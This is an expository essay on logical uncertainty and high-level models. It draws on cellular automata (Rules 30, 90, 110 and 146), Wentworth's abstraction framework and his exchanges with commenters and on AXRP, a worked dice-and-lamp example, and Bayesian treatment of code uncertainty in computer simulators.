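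Now consider the cell 28 places left of centre at step 100. A route to it has to go left 64 times and right 36 times, so the number of routes is $\binom{100}{36}$. This number has 28 digits, but we only need to know whether it is odd. By a theorem of the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas, $\binom{n}{k}$ is odd exactly when, in binary, $n$ has a 1 in every place where $k$ has a 1. Here

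$$100 = 1100100_2, \qquad 36 = 0100100_2.$$

Both of the 1s in 36 are in places where 100 also has a 1, so the coefficient is odd and the cell is black. The cell two places to the right depends on $\binom{100}{37}$. In binary, 37 is 0100101, and its last 1 is in a place where 100 has a 0, so that cell is white.

The same theorem shows that only eight cells in the row are black, because there are eight ways to choose some, all or none of the three 1s in the binary form of 100. Filling in every row up to step 100 would take about 10,000 cell updates. Nobody could fill in the rows up to step $10^{100}$, but the binary check would only involve numbers of 333 binary digits.

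### Rule 30's centre column

The middle cells of Rule 30's rows begin black, black, white, black, black, and nobody has found a comparable way to look far ahead in this column. The obvious method is to run the rule, which takes roughly $n^2$ cell updates to reach step $n$. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered \$30,000 for answers to three questions:

- Does the column ever settle into a repeating pattern?
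- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the $n$th cell always take at least about $n$ steps of computation?

Seven years later, in October 2026, the *Rule 30* page on Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, a site about unsolved problems, still listed all three problems as open.

The column looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram reports that its first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. A billion tosses of a fair coin would miss an even split by at least this much about one time in nine. It therefore seems right to assign a probability of 1/2 to black for a distant cell that nobody has computed, although the count doesn't prove that the nearly even split continues.

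As with the digits of π, a logical inductor's price for "this cell is black" depends on whether an efficient program can compute the cell's colour in time. On day $n$, such a program can run the rule to find the cell at step $n$, which takes only about $n^2$ updates, but it can't run the rule as far as step $2^n$. The price for the cell at step $2^n$ would approach 50 cents if the colours are pseudorandom, with black half the time, but 50 cents would be a poor price if there were a fast enough shortcut.

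Mathematicians have proved some things about Rule 30. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two of its columns can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that the rule also works sideways:

$$l = \text{new cell} \oplus (c \text{ or } r).$$

Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the column to their left, which determines the next, and so on. If both columns repeated, everything to their left would repeat too, which is impossible when the pattern grows from one black cell. The argument needs two columns, so it doesn't settle the question about the centre column.

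Some cells near the edge of the pattern can be worked out by a shortcut. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler describes a proof that each diagonal line of cells running alongside the right edge repeats after a certain number of rows, and that this period is always a power of 2. The 54th diagonal repeats every 4,194,304 rows and is white whenever the row number is a multiple of that period. Since $10^{100}$ is such a multiple, the 54th diagonal is white at step $10^{100}$. Nobody knows the colour of the centre cell in the same row. It lies on roughly the $10^{100}$th diagonal, and knowing that diagonal's period would not help to find it.

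### Computational irreducibility and weak emergence

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to working out what it will do. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* explains the idea by contrasting such a system with an idealised planet orbiting an idealised star. A formula gives the planet's position after a million orbits without anyone tracing each orbit. To learn what an irreducible system does in a million steps, one has to run it for a million steps or do an equally large computation.

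Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld note in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that Wolfram's view that most complex-looking rules are irreducible is based on numerical experiments. This view is a hypothesis that is hard to test. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they call the definition of irreducibility "somewhat loose", because people can disagree about how to compare the running times of different kinds of computer. Wolfram also allows that an irreducible system may have some "superficial" shortcuts, but he does not clearly distinguish these from real ones.

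The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to explain what it means for large-scale behaviour to emerge from small parts. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he called a large-scale feature weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale facts and rules but can be derived only by simulation. One of his examples is the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, which is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. The pattern spreads irregularly for 1,103 steps and then settles down, with each step following from the one before. Bedau called this emergence weak to distinguish it from the stronger claim that a whole has powers that its parts and their interactions can't account for.

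Weak emergence, unlike logical uncertainty, doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Someone who has watched the R pentomino settle is no longer uncertain about its fate, but that fate is still weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it. A beginner who has never heard of binomial coefficients may be as unsure about Rule 90 as about Rule 30, but Rule 90's pattern is not weakly emergent, because it can be derived from Lucas's theorem without a simulation. Rule 30's centre column may be weakly emergent, but proving this would require showing that no shortcut exists, and Wolfram's third question is still open.

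### What the proofs about Rule 110 rule out

The strongest proofs of difficulty concern Rule 110. Under this rule, a new cell is black if the cell above it or that cell's right neighbour is black, unless all three cells above are black. Some starting rows produce gliders, small patterns that travel across a regular background and interact when they collide. Matthew Cook proved that the rule is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

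This makes some questions about it impossible to answer in general. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an example from Cook's work: given the middle segment of a starting row, will a type of glider called F ever appear? No algorithm can answer this correctly for every segment. The difficulty comes from asking about an unlimited number of steps. Someone can always find the state of one cell at step 1,000 by running the rule.

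For questions of that limited kind, the relevant proof is about speed. A computer with enough processors can update a whole row at once, so it needs about $t$ rounds to simulate $t$ steps. A shortcut, as *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* describes it, would reduce this to some fixed power of $\log t$. For a million steps, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400, while the simulation takes a million rounds. The class NC contains the problems that parallel computers can solve this quickly, and the class P contains those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

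Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, as *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports. This means that every problem in P can be efficiently turned into a question about what Rule 110 will do. A shortcut for predicting Rule 110 would therefore give a shortcut for every problem in P, and the classes NC and P would be the same. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) reports a belief, rather than a proof, that the two classes differ.

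*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that finding a cell in row $N$ of Rule 110 "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". The proof does not establish this. Even if NC and P differ, P-completeness rules out only the very large savings that define NC. A method that found a cell after $t$ steps in $\sqrt{t}$ rounds could still exist, and would reduce a million rounds to a thousand.

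The proof also covers all starting rows together, including elaborate ones designed to carry out a computation. It doesn't show that any particular row is hard to predict. Most of the 256 rules have some easy starting rows, such as an all-white row that stays white forever. So even if someone found a similar proof for Rule 30, it would not answer Wolfram's question about the pattern that grows from a single black cell.

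### Predicting blocks of cells

Physicists seldom want to know what every particle will do, and Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether irreducible automata become predictable when we ask for less detail. Their method divides the row into blocks of $N$ cells, sorts the $2^N$ possible blocks into groups, and gives each group a colour. A grouping works only if the colours of three neighbouring blocks determine the middle block's colour $N$ steps later, regardless of the individual cells inside the blocks.

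If this holds without exception, the blocks follow a rule of their own. Let $f$ be the original rule, $g$ the rule for blocks, and $P$ the grouping. Then for every starting row $a$ and every number of steps $t$,

$$P\bigl(f^{Nt}(a)\bigr) = g^{t}\bigl(P(a)\bigr).$$

Running the cells for $Nt$ steps and then grouping them gives the same result as grouping them at the start and running the blocks for $t$ steps. The high-level model therefore predicts the colours of the blocks exactly, although it can't be used to answer most questions about single cells.

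Nobody has a formula for finding good groupings, so Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for them by computer. There are $2^{2^N}-2$ ways to sort blocks of $N$ cells into black and white, excluding the two that give every block the same colour. That is 65,534 for blocks of four cells and more than four billion for blocks of five, and they tried every possibility only up to four. They also ran a search that allowed more than two colours. It treated two kinds of block as one, then merged any others that had to match as a result, until it had either a consistent rule or only one colour left.

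Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working grouping for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions that swap black and white. They couldn't tell whether these rules are impossible to summarise, but suspected they only lacked the computing power to try larger blocks.

#### Rule 146 and its black triplets

Under Rule 146, a new cell is black if the three cells above it are all black, or if only the left or only the right one is black. The rows look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black. Rule 128 is very easy to predict because black regions shrink from both ends.

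It can be checked by hand that under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in the row above, those five only from seven, and so on. Three neighbouring cells will all be black at step 1,000 if and only if the 2,003 cells centred above them were all black at the start. Someone who finds a white cell among the 2,003 knows at once that the three cells will not all be black, but may have no idea what colour each will be.

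Grouping the blocks this way throws away details that affect later cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of a starting row and found that the differences spread through later rows in a complicated pattern without dying out. But if the change doesn't alter which blocks are all black at the start, it never alters which are all black later.

The gain is limited, however, because a black triplet at step 10 requires a run of 23 black cells in the starting row, and such runs are rare in a random row. After a few steps, the high-level model of most random rows would be almost entirely white. Its predictions are correct, but they give little information about the random-looking activity that makes Rule 146 interesting. Also, no one has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

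Rule 184 has a more natural summary. If a black cell is a car and a white cell is empty road, each car moves one place to the right whenever the place ahead is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair contained no cars, one or two. These three values follow their own rule, which describes empty road, flowing traffic and jams without specifying which place a car occupies when it is alone in its pair.

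#### Rule 110 again

For Rule 110, which is provably universal, the easy high-level model carries almost no information. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. If a block of five cells counts as black only when it has exactly this sequence, every block becomes white after the first high-level step and remains white. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this example trivial. It shows only that an irreducible system can have some predictable feature.

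Their other summaries of Rule 110 keep much more information. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks because the details that distinguished them had no lasting effect on the automaton. The remaining system is as complex as Rule 110 itself, so eliminating these blocks shortens the calculation but doesn't make the outcome predictable in general. *Prediction* (2010) therefore overstates the result when it describes Rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" at a coarser level.

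Israeli and Goldenfeld could construct a clearer case by running two rules side by side. Each cell contains a letter, which follows Rule 110, and a digit, which follows Rule 128. Predicting both is as hard as predicting Rule 110, but predicting the digits alone is easy. The construction is artificial because the letters and digits never affect each other, but it proves that a nontrivial high-level model can be easy to predict even when the low-level system is irreducible.

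They also argue that nearly every cellular automaton has some summary if the blocks are large enough. The evidence is numerical, and much of it comes from trivial summaries like the one for Rule 110, in which a certain block can never appear after the start. An observer who learns that such a block will be absent is still unsure about almost everything else.

The remaining logical uncertainty therefore depends on the question as well as on the system and the reasoner's computing power. Someone who knows the whole starting row may be certain about black triplets but unable to improve on a probability of 1/2 for the colour of a single cell.

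### Not knowing whether a shortcut exists

Whether a long calculation has a shortcut is often logically uncertain too. Wolfram recalls that until the 1990s people assumed that nobody could compute the $n$th digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip the earlier digits when computing π in binary. The method follows from the definition of π, which people already knew.

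A much more widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, failed in October 2026. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm that one of Anthropic's Claude models had found without human input. OpenAI independently published a refutation at about the same time.

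Even so, nobody can use OpenAI's shortcut on an actual problem. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. A shortcut for Rule 30's centre column might likewise exist but not help someone who has to bet on the cell at step $10^{100}$.

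## A tree, a street map and a Python script: facts set aside and facts never held

A physicist who measures the temperature of a gas and a person who groups the cells of an automaton into blocks are both using a high-level model. The physicist never knew where the molecules were, while the other person knows the colour of every cell but sets most of that knowledge aside because working through all of it would take too long. Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty a probability from such a model represents. It looks statistical in the physicist's case and logical in the case of the automaton.

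Demski and Garrabrant explain why Emmy, who is smaller than her world, needs high-level models. Even if she knew the world's basic facts, she couldn't work out most of their consequences, so she has to think in terms of things like tables and chairs. Standard probability theory doesn't explain well how she should do this. It is as if she had several models of the same world, some more accurate than others. Her limited computing power makes her use the rougher ones most of the time, and she needs some way to decide when to switch to a finer one. The models may also contradict one another, which can be harmless, because high-level models are approximate, or a sign that one of them has a serious fault.

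The engineer with the blueprint of the black box has an exact model of the machine, which she can't work through, and a rough one, which gives the left chute a probability of 70%. Bayes' theorem weighs rival hypotheses, but these two models aren't rivals, because she is already sure that the exact one is right. The standard theory therefore gives the rough model no weight, although it is the only one she can use.

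### Odds for a machine that someone understands

In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Charlie Steiner (writing as Manfred, 2015) tried to explain why rough models work. The post starts from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which an ideal reasoner finds every program that reproduces the data so far and takes a weighted average of their predictions. A real supercomputer given fifty years of stock prices would run out of time before it found any useful program that reproduced them all. Successful forecasters instead smooth the data, filter out what they can't explain, and use models that they know to be slightly wrong.

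Manfred proposes attaching a list of corrections to the approximate model. The model and the list together reproduce the data exactly, so the ideal theory allows the pair, and favours it if the pair is shorter than the data. If a model gets 1% of a million-bit record wrong, in places that follow no pattern, the most efficient list of corrections takes about 81,000 bits. The approximate model is then worth having if it takes up less than about 919,000 bits.

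The post then turns to Soares and Fallenstein's machine. A method for logical uncertainty, as Manfred uses the term, takes a description of the machine and the laws of physics and returns a probability for each chute, using a reasonable amount of computing. A simplified physics can do this. For example, someone who can't calculate a coin's flight may still know that coins flipped that way land heads half the time. Manfred asks whether the simplified physics is therefore a logical uncertainty method.

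There is a catch, which Manfred points out at once. The odds that one model gives are not the whole of the reasoner's uncertainty, because she may also be unsure how far to trust the model. Suppose the engineer has two simplified models of the machine. One ignores friction and sends the ball left every time. The other includes friction, crudely, and sends it left 30% of the time. There is no uncertainty in the frictionless model at all, but she would be foolish to rely on it completely. If she trusts the two models equally, her probability for the left chute is

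$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65.$$

Deciding how far she should trust each model is much harder. She could go by how well the models have done on other machines. The market in *Logical Induction* does something similar, since traders who rely on bad models run out of money. Measuring how much detail a model leaves out isn't enough. Manfred considered this first but gave it up because a small change in the initial conditions can send a hurricane along a very different route.

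Manfred also left open how the engineer can use the frictionless model and still, in some sense, believe in friction. Someone who has learned the laws of physics and then uses a simpler model to make a prediction shouldn't conclude that the laws have stopped applying. This is the same difficulty as Demski and Garrabrant's, and the list of corrections doesn't remove it.

The same approach might work for purely mathematical questions. A predictor given many problems and their solutions could learn simple programs that solve easy problems and estimate probabilities for the answers to hard ones. Manfred was less sure about questions such as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Long searches for fast methods have failed, so many people believe the answer is no. A predictor that looks for simple patterns would give the same answer,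 but Manfred asked whether that is the right way to reason. People had accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on much the same grounds.

### What makes a summary valid

In his 2020 forum post *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, John Wentworth asks when it is correct to use a high-level model. His basic answer is that the high-level and low-level models must give the same answers to some class of questions. His 2019 post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* uses a street map of New York City as an example. To find out how far Times Square is from the Met, you measure the distance between their symbols and apply the map's scale. The answer is right even though the map leaves out potholes, power lines and the fronts of buildings.

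The match can be approximate. An engineer can treat a group of transistors as a logic gate, with 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both counting as 0. This predicts the output correctly except in rare cases when electrical noise causes an error.

It would be tedious to check a model one query at a time, so Wentworth uses a more convenient condition. A high-level variable should contain everything in the low-level details that matters far away. Astronomers who study the motion of distant stars treat each star as a single point with a mass, a position and a momentum. The plasma inside each star is in constant turmoil, but almost none of this affects other stars. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the full details of two stars, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the summaries, the condition is

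$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid S_1, S_2) = P(X_1 \mid S_1)\,P(X_2 \mid S_2).$$

The details of the two stars are independent once the summaries are known. To allow for another star's influence when predicting a flare on the Sun, an astronomer needs that star's mass and position but can ignore its flares. If those flares did help the prediction, the summary would be missing something it should contain. The condition and the model both fail for stars that pass so close that they tear each other apart.

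What counts as "far away" can depend on direction. In a 2022 interview, Wentworth discussed a house with an antenna that beams out an episode of *The Simpsons* along a narrow line. Only people in the beam need a summary of the house that includes the episode.

A reader of the 2020 post asked what happens if two distant stars are identical by chance, since this would hardly spoil a calculation of the Sun's path. Wentworth agreed. Two dice can show the same number and still be independent. The condition fails only when the details are systematically related, so that learning about one star would change what an informed astronomer expects of the other.

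Israeli and Goldenfeld's blocks of cells met a stricter requirement, because the blocks' colours always determined later colours exactly. Wentworth's condition is about probabilities and can hold approximately. This makes it suitable for stars and streets, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

### Two copies of one program

Wentworth wanted the condition for a problem in decision theory in which two computers run the same program, both fully know the set-up, and the outcome depends on what both choose. According to functional decision theory and its predecessors, each copy should act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth hoped to reach a similar conclusion by asking what a valid description of the copies looks like.

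Calling a program an agent means using a high-level model of it. The model includes the fact that the program picks whatever output best serves some objective, but omits its loops, arithmetic and data structures. Two copies of the same program share these omitted details.

The description "prints the largest number in a list" doesn't specify a method. One program might sort the list first, while another might go through it once and store the largest number so far. Someone who knows only the description might give each method a probability of 1/2. If two computers run copies of the same program, treating their methods as independent given the description would give a probability of 1/4 that both sort. The correct probability is 1/2, because if one copy sorts, so does the other.

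A high-level model of either copy alone therefore fails the test. Wentworth's remedy is to treat both copies and their source code as one agent. This works only if the whole system pursues some objective, which an arbitrary pair of programs won't. He adds that the condition explains why an agent might want to choose at random. Random choices can make the details of one copy independent of the other's, so each can again be described separately.

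Both copies print the largest number whichever method they use, so if only the output matters, it's unclear why anyone should care that the methods match. Wentworth raised this objection himself and called the gap "glaring". He tentatively answered that an agent should not treat its own output as known, because knowing its own choices can lead it into paradoxes. While the output is unknown, knowing that the methods match is useful evidence that the outputs will match too.

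This answer works well for programs whose output nobody can predict. Suppose both copies compute the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π. Someone who can't compute the digit, gives each value a probability of 1/2 and treats the computers as independent will give a probability of 1/4 to both printing 1. The right figure is 1/2, because both copies print the same digit. This time the mistake concerns the output, and it could cost a bettor money. Treating the copies as independent would do a logically omniscient reasoner no harm, because she would already know what each one will print. So the match between the copies matters to the outcome here only because somebody is logically uncertain.

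Wentworth found his own answer "hand-wavy". He had hoped to leave logical uncertainty out of the theory until much later.

### The exchange under the post

One reader told him that he couldn't, and quoted Manfred's passage about the Rube Goldberg machine, including the suggestion that a simplified physics is a logical uncertainty method. The quotation stopped just before Manfred's warning about uncertainty between models.

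Wentworth replied that he had spent months thinking about real uses of abstraction and didn't think that this was the main one. In most cases, he wrote, people have only ever had a summary of a system, like the physicist with her thermometer. He gave three examples:

- Someone who hears that there is a tree over there doesn't know its species, its size or which way its branches point.
- A street map of New York City doesn't show lane markings, potholes or the widths of the streets.
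- Someone who runs a Python script doesn't usually know what the transistors in the computer will do. Wentworth allowed that for some people this might be a matter of logical uncertainty, but he didn't know the details of the processor's design.

The tree and the map fit his view. No amount of thought about the word "tree" will reveal the species, and a person with only the map has to visit a street to find its potholes.

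Uncertainty about what happens when a Python script runs can be logical or empirical, depending on the question. If a programmer has read a script that needs no input but hasn't worked out what it prints, her uncertainty about the output is logical. Her uncertainty about the transistors is empirical, because different processors run the same script in different ways and she doesn't know how hers does it. A chip designer who had the full plans and the exact state of the machine could in principle calculate what the transistors will do, so any uncertainty he had about them would be logical too.

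The reader agreed that these were good points but replied that discarding even a few facts brings in a little logical uncertainty. People often leave out more than they need to. For example, they may treat someone as an agent pursuing goals despite knowing details about that person that don't fit. On the reader's account, the uncertainty is statistical if they never knew the details, and one could call it logical if they knew them and discarded them. The reader added that either way "it's still the same model with the same benefits."

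The reader also noticed that "throwing away information" is an odd phrase if entropy measures information, because a crude model can give sharper probabilities than the best available one. The engineer's frictionless model, for example, gives the left chute a probability of 1. The phrase makes more sense in terms of Manfred's list of corrections, since a model that has discarded more will need a longer list, however sharp its probabilities are.

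The benefits that the reader had in mind include planning. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is 0. The usual formula for judging the other option then breaks down:

$$P(\text{gets 5} \mid \text{takes 5}) = \frac{P(\text{gets 5 and takes 5})}{P(\text{takes 5})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

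A rougher model avoids this by treating the agent as able to take either bill and keep the one it takes, so both options get sensible values. This works equally well whether the agent has never seen its own program or has it stored but leaves it out of the calculation.

Wentworth's last reply was that his picture never contains contradictory information to throw away. Every high-level model comes with a set of queries that it answers correctly, roughly those that don't involve variables "close together", such as two points inside the same star. The model gives no answer to other queries, so low-level facts can't contradict it.

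He seems right about contradiction. A street map may show an avenue as a line one millimetre wide, which is wrong at the map's scale, but nobody uses the map to measure an avenue's width. The difficulty is knowing which queries are safe, because that often follows from low-level facts in ways nobody has worked out. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew the rule for every automaton they studied but still had to search by computer for groupings that worked. A person who uses a grouping without checking it is logically uncertain about whether its answers are right. The engineer has the same kind of doubt about her frictionless model, so the warning missing from the reader's quotation was the part that best supported the reader's case.

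The disagreement over labels is easier to settle. If one model can serve both a person who never had the details and a person who set them aside, the model can't determine whether the uncertainty is statistical or logical. That depends on which facts the person has and what she is asking. Another commenter made a related point, that rationality in general is about what a particular reasoner should believe from their own point of view. Wentworth answered that this dependence on a point of view was largely what he had been trying to remove from the interpretation of probability. It is hard to see how an interpretation without it could include logical uncertainty, since the engineer and an ideal reasoner can have the same blueprint and differ only in how much they have worked out.

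### Two dice and a lamp

An example with two dice separates the cases. A computer program rolls two simulated dice. A lamp in another building then flashes once for every spot, so a roll of 2 and 5 should give seven flashes. The lamp is old, and each flash fails one time in ten, independently of the others. If $Y$ is the number of flashes that people in the other building see, the dice affect it only through their total:

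$$P(Y \mid D_1, D_2) = P(Y \mid D_1 + D_2).$$

The total is therefore a valid summary of the dice for any question about the lamp. When the total is 7, the probability that people see all seven flashes is $0.9^7$, or about 48%.

A program simulates rolling two dice, which come up 2 and 5. Ruth hears only that the total is 7. Omar sees both dice but uses only the total in his calculations. Clara has the program's code and its seed, the starting number from which it calculates every roll, but she hasn't run the program.

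Clara has all the facts that determine the roll, but at first she makes the worst forecast of the three because she has to allow for every total from 2 to 12. If she treats the program as a pair of fair dice, she puts the probability that people see seven flashes at only about 16%, while the other two put it at 48%. When somebody tells her that the total is 7, she moves to 48% too. Clara learns something from being told the total, although an ideal reasoner with the code and the seed would not have.

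| Question | Ruth | Omar | Clara, after hearing the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people see seven flashes? | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Was the first die a 2? | 1/6, until she asks someone who saw it | certain, if he uses what he saw | 1/6, until she runs the program |
| Will the next roll be a double six? | 1/36, until it happens | 1/36, until it happens | 1/36, until she runs the program |

Omar, Ruth and Clara would all give the same answer to a question about the lamp. A question about the first die would distinguish Omar from the other two. Ruth and Clara differ only in how they can find the answer, since Ruth has to get it from outside and Clara can calculate it. For the next roll, Omar is in the same position as Ruth, because what he saw doesn't help him predict it.

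Omar is the person the reader of Wentworth's post had in mind, someone who had the details and discarded them. But "logical uncertainty" doesn't describe him well. If he remembers the 2 and the 5, he isn't uncertain about the first die, even though his model would give it a probability of 1/6. If he has forgotten them, he is in Ruth's position, and thinking harder won't bring them back. Setting facts aside goes with logical uncertainty when someone, like Clara or the engineer, still has the facts but would need a long calculation to get from them to the answer.

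Omar's shortcut also loses no information about the lamp. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth gives the example of repeatedly measuring a quantity with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve. However many measurements there are, their mean and standard deviation can replace the full list without losing any information about that quantity. He links this to the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. As he describes it, summaries that stay the same size however much data comes in exist only for one family of probability distributions. These are the ones that Jaynes's rule of greatest entropy produces when the observer knows certain averages.

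The total summarises everything about the dice that matters for the lamp, but it doesn't make the two dice independent. Ruth gives 1/6 to a 2 on the first die and 1/6 to a 5 on the second. Multiplying these would give 1/36 for both together, but the right answer is 1/6, because with a total of 7, a 2 on the first die means a 5 on the second. In Wentworth's terms the dice are "close together", so they can't be treated as separate.

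Clara's figures have a weakness that Ruth's and Omar's don't. All three treat the program as a pair of fair dice, but she has the code and could check. Suppose that the program calculates each new number from the last by the rule

$$x \mapsto ax + c \bmod 2^{32},$$

where $a$ and $c$ are odd, and that it turns each number into a die roll by dividing by 6 and adding 1 to the remainder. An even number then always leads to an odd one, and an odd number to an even one. If the seed is even, the first number is odd. Its remainder is also odd, so the first die must be even, and the second must be odd.

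Clara can see this without running the program. The only rolls left that total 7 are 2 and 5, 4 and 3, and 6 and 1, so her probability that the first die was a 2 rises from 1/6 to 1/3. The next two dice will also be one even and one odd, which makes a double six impossible. Her answer of 1/36 was poor, although it would have been reasonable for someone without the code. A programming language that handled logical uncertainty would have to do this sort of reasoning automatically. In the comments on his 2015 post, Manfred noted that existing probabilistic programming tools deal with programs that contain random variables, whereas logical uncertainty is about programs that contain none.

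### Probability in a deterministic world

Wentworth's side of the dispute depends on his view of where uncertainty comes from. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed him on this view by asking why anyone needs probabilities if the world is deterministic.

Wentworth's example was a billiard table. Every collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction, so a very small error soon makes the positions of all the balls unpredictable. If the error in position doubles as well, an error of one nanometre grows to the width of a ball in about 26 collisions. The initial error comes from the observer's instruments, since neither an eye nor a ruler can detect a difference of one nanometre in a ball's position.

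Filan was not satisfied. In the physics he accepts, two different states of the world never develop into the same later state, so no information about the past is lost. The observer is part of that world, so if chaos makes everything sensitive to everything else, the observer's body should be an excellent record of where the balls were.

Wentworth gave two answers. First, information is lost between the table and the observer, because many arrangements of the balls produce the same observation, even if different arrangements on the table never evolve into the same one. Second, chaos makes each later state depend on finer and finer details of the initial state, as in the doubling map, but that doesn't mean everything records everything. Ten bits about the table may eventually depend on a hundred bits about how it started, but they can't contain all hundred.

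His next, more general reason was that people are small. A human body contains thousands of moles of water, each about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, and the rest of the universe contains vastly more. One person's state can't encode both itself and the state of everything else, so everyone is missing most of the facts. On this account, our uncertainty about the world is statistical, as he had said of the tree and the map.

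This argument is about storage, whereas Soares and Fallenstein's engineer lacks time. A large universe can have a short description. Rule 30's pattern spreads without limit, yet the rule and the single black cell fit on one line. Wentworth allowed for this case by saying the argument holds unless the rest of the universe has some "extremely simple structure". Demski and Garrabrant's agent, who knows the true physics and initial conditions, would need to live in such a universe. She could store every basic fact about it and still be unable to say what most of it contained, but the argument from storage would no longer show that her uncertainty was statistical.

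Filan came close to this point when he asked whether the universe began in a low-entropy state, which might be easy to encode. Wentworth wasn't aware that it had. Even a low-entropy start wouldn't be enough, because an enormous number of microstates could fit it, and somebody would have to know which one was real.

Wentworth's emphasis seems right for ordinary purposes. Nobody has a complete description of a tree, so it matters little that nobody could calculate with one. His account is less convincing as a general theory of high-level models, because people also use them when no facts are missing.

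### Where there are no missing facts

The clearest examples of setting facts aside come from arithmetic. Someone can find the last digit of $7^{1{,}000{,}003}$ from the remainder when the exponent is divided by 4. They know the whole exponent but discard most of that information to save work. The remainder is a high-level description of the exponent that determines the last digit exactly, so it leaves neither kind of uncertainty about the digit.

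Wentworth's condition is little help here. An ideal reasoner gives every mathematical fact probability 1, and facts with probability 1 are independent of each other whatever one conditions on, because $1 = 1 \times 1$. Any summary passes the test, even an empty one, so the condition can't pick out the remainder as a good summary. On AXRP, Wentworth admitted that his framework doesn't handle mathematical concepts such as groups and fields, although he considers them very natural abstractions. He expected a more general version to cover them, probably using category theory, which describes mathematical structures through the mappings between them. He doubted that anyone alive understood category theory well enough to write that version.

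The condition does have some content for a reasoner who hasn't finished calculating. She might know that the last digits of powers of seven repeat every four powers, but not yet have divided either exponent by 4. She gives a probability of 1/4 to $7^{1{,}000{,}003}$ ending in 3, and the same to $7^{1{,}000{,}007}$. Because the exponents differ by 4, she can see that the two digits must be equal, so she also gives 1/4 to both being 3, rather than the 1/16 she would give if they were independent. Once she learns that both exponents leave a remainder of 3, she is certain of each digit and can learn nothing more about one from the other. The remainder then plays the same role for the two digits as mass and position do for two stars. But the standard theory doesn't allow her initial probabilities of 1/4, because she already had all the facts.

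## An expensive computer simulation that has not been run

Statisticians who work with large computer models routinely assign probabilities to outputs they have not computed. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, calls such a model a simulator and writes it as a function $y = f(x)$, with inputs $x$ and output $y$. The same inputs always give the same output, so the user already has everything that determines the output, namely the code and the inputs. But a thorough study of how the output depends on the inputs may take a million runs. At one second per run, that takes about 11.5 days, and some simulators take hours per run.

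Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) call the resulting gap "code uncertainty" in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. They write that it isn't realistic to treat an output as known "before we actually run the code and see that output", in a passage that UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* reproduces.

### Six sources of uncertainty

Kennedy and O'Hagan list six sources of uncertainty in using a simulator, the last of which is code uncertainty. One of their test cases was a release of radiation at Tomsk, in Russia, and the examples in the table are for a hypothetical simulator of such an accident.

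| Source | Example | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty: nobody knows the right value of an input | How much material escaped | Empirical |
| Model inadequacy: the code is wrong on average even with the right inputs | The code leaves out a range of hills | Mostly empirical |
| Residual variability: the real process varies under the same stated conditions | Gusts of wind | Empirical |
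| Parametric variability: the user leaves some inputs unspecified | Next month's weather | Empirical |
| Observation error | A faulty reading from a radiation meter | Empirical |
| Code uncertainty: nobody has computed the output | The fallout that the code predicts for a village | Logical |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), a review of methods for nuclear reactor models, supports the last row. It notes that code uncertainty falls to zero when researchers run the original code instead of a substitute that needs less computing, so more computing removes this uncertainty without any new facts about the reactor.

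Model inadequacy is harder to classify. Volodina and Challenor (2021), in *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility*, give the example of climate models, which divide the globe into cells 100 to 300 kilometres wide. Clouds are too small for such a grid, so the models only approximate their effects. If scientists know the equations for moving air but lack the computing power to solve them on a finer grid, that part of the error is logical, while any error due to undiscovered physics is empirical.

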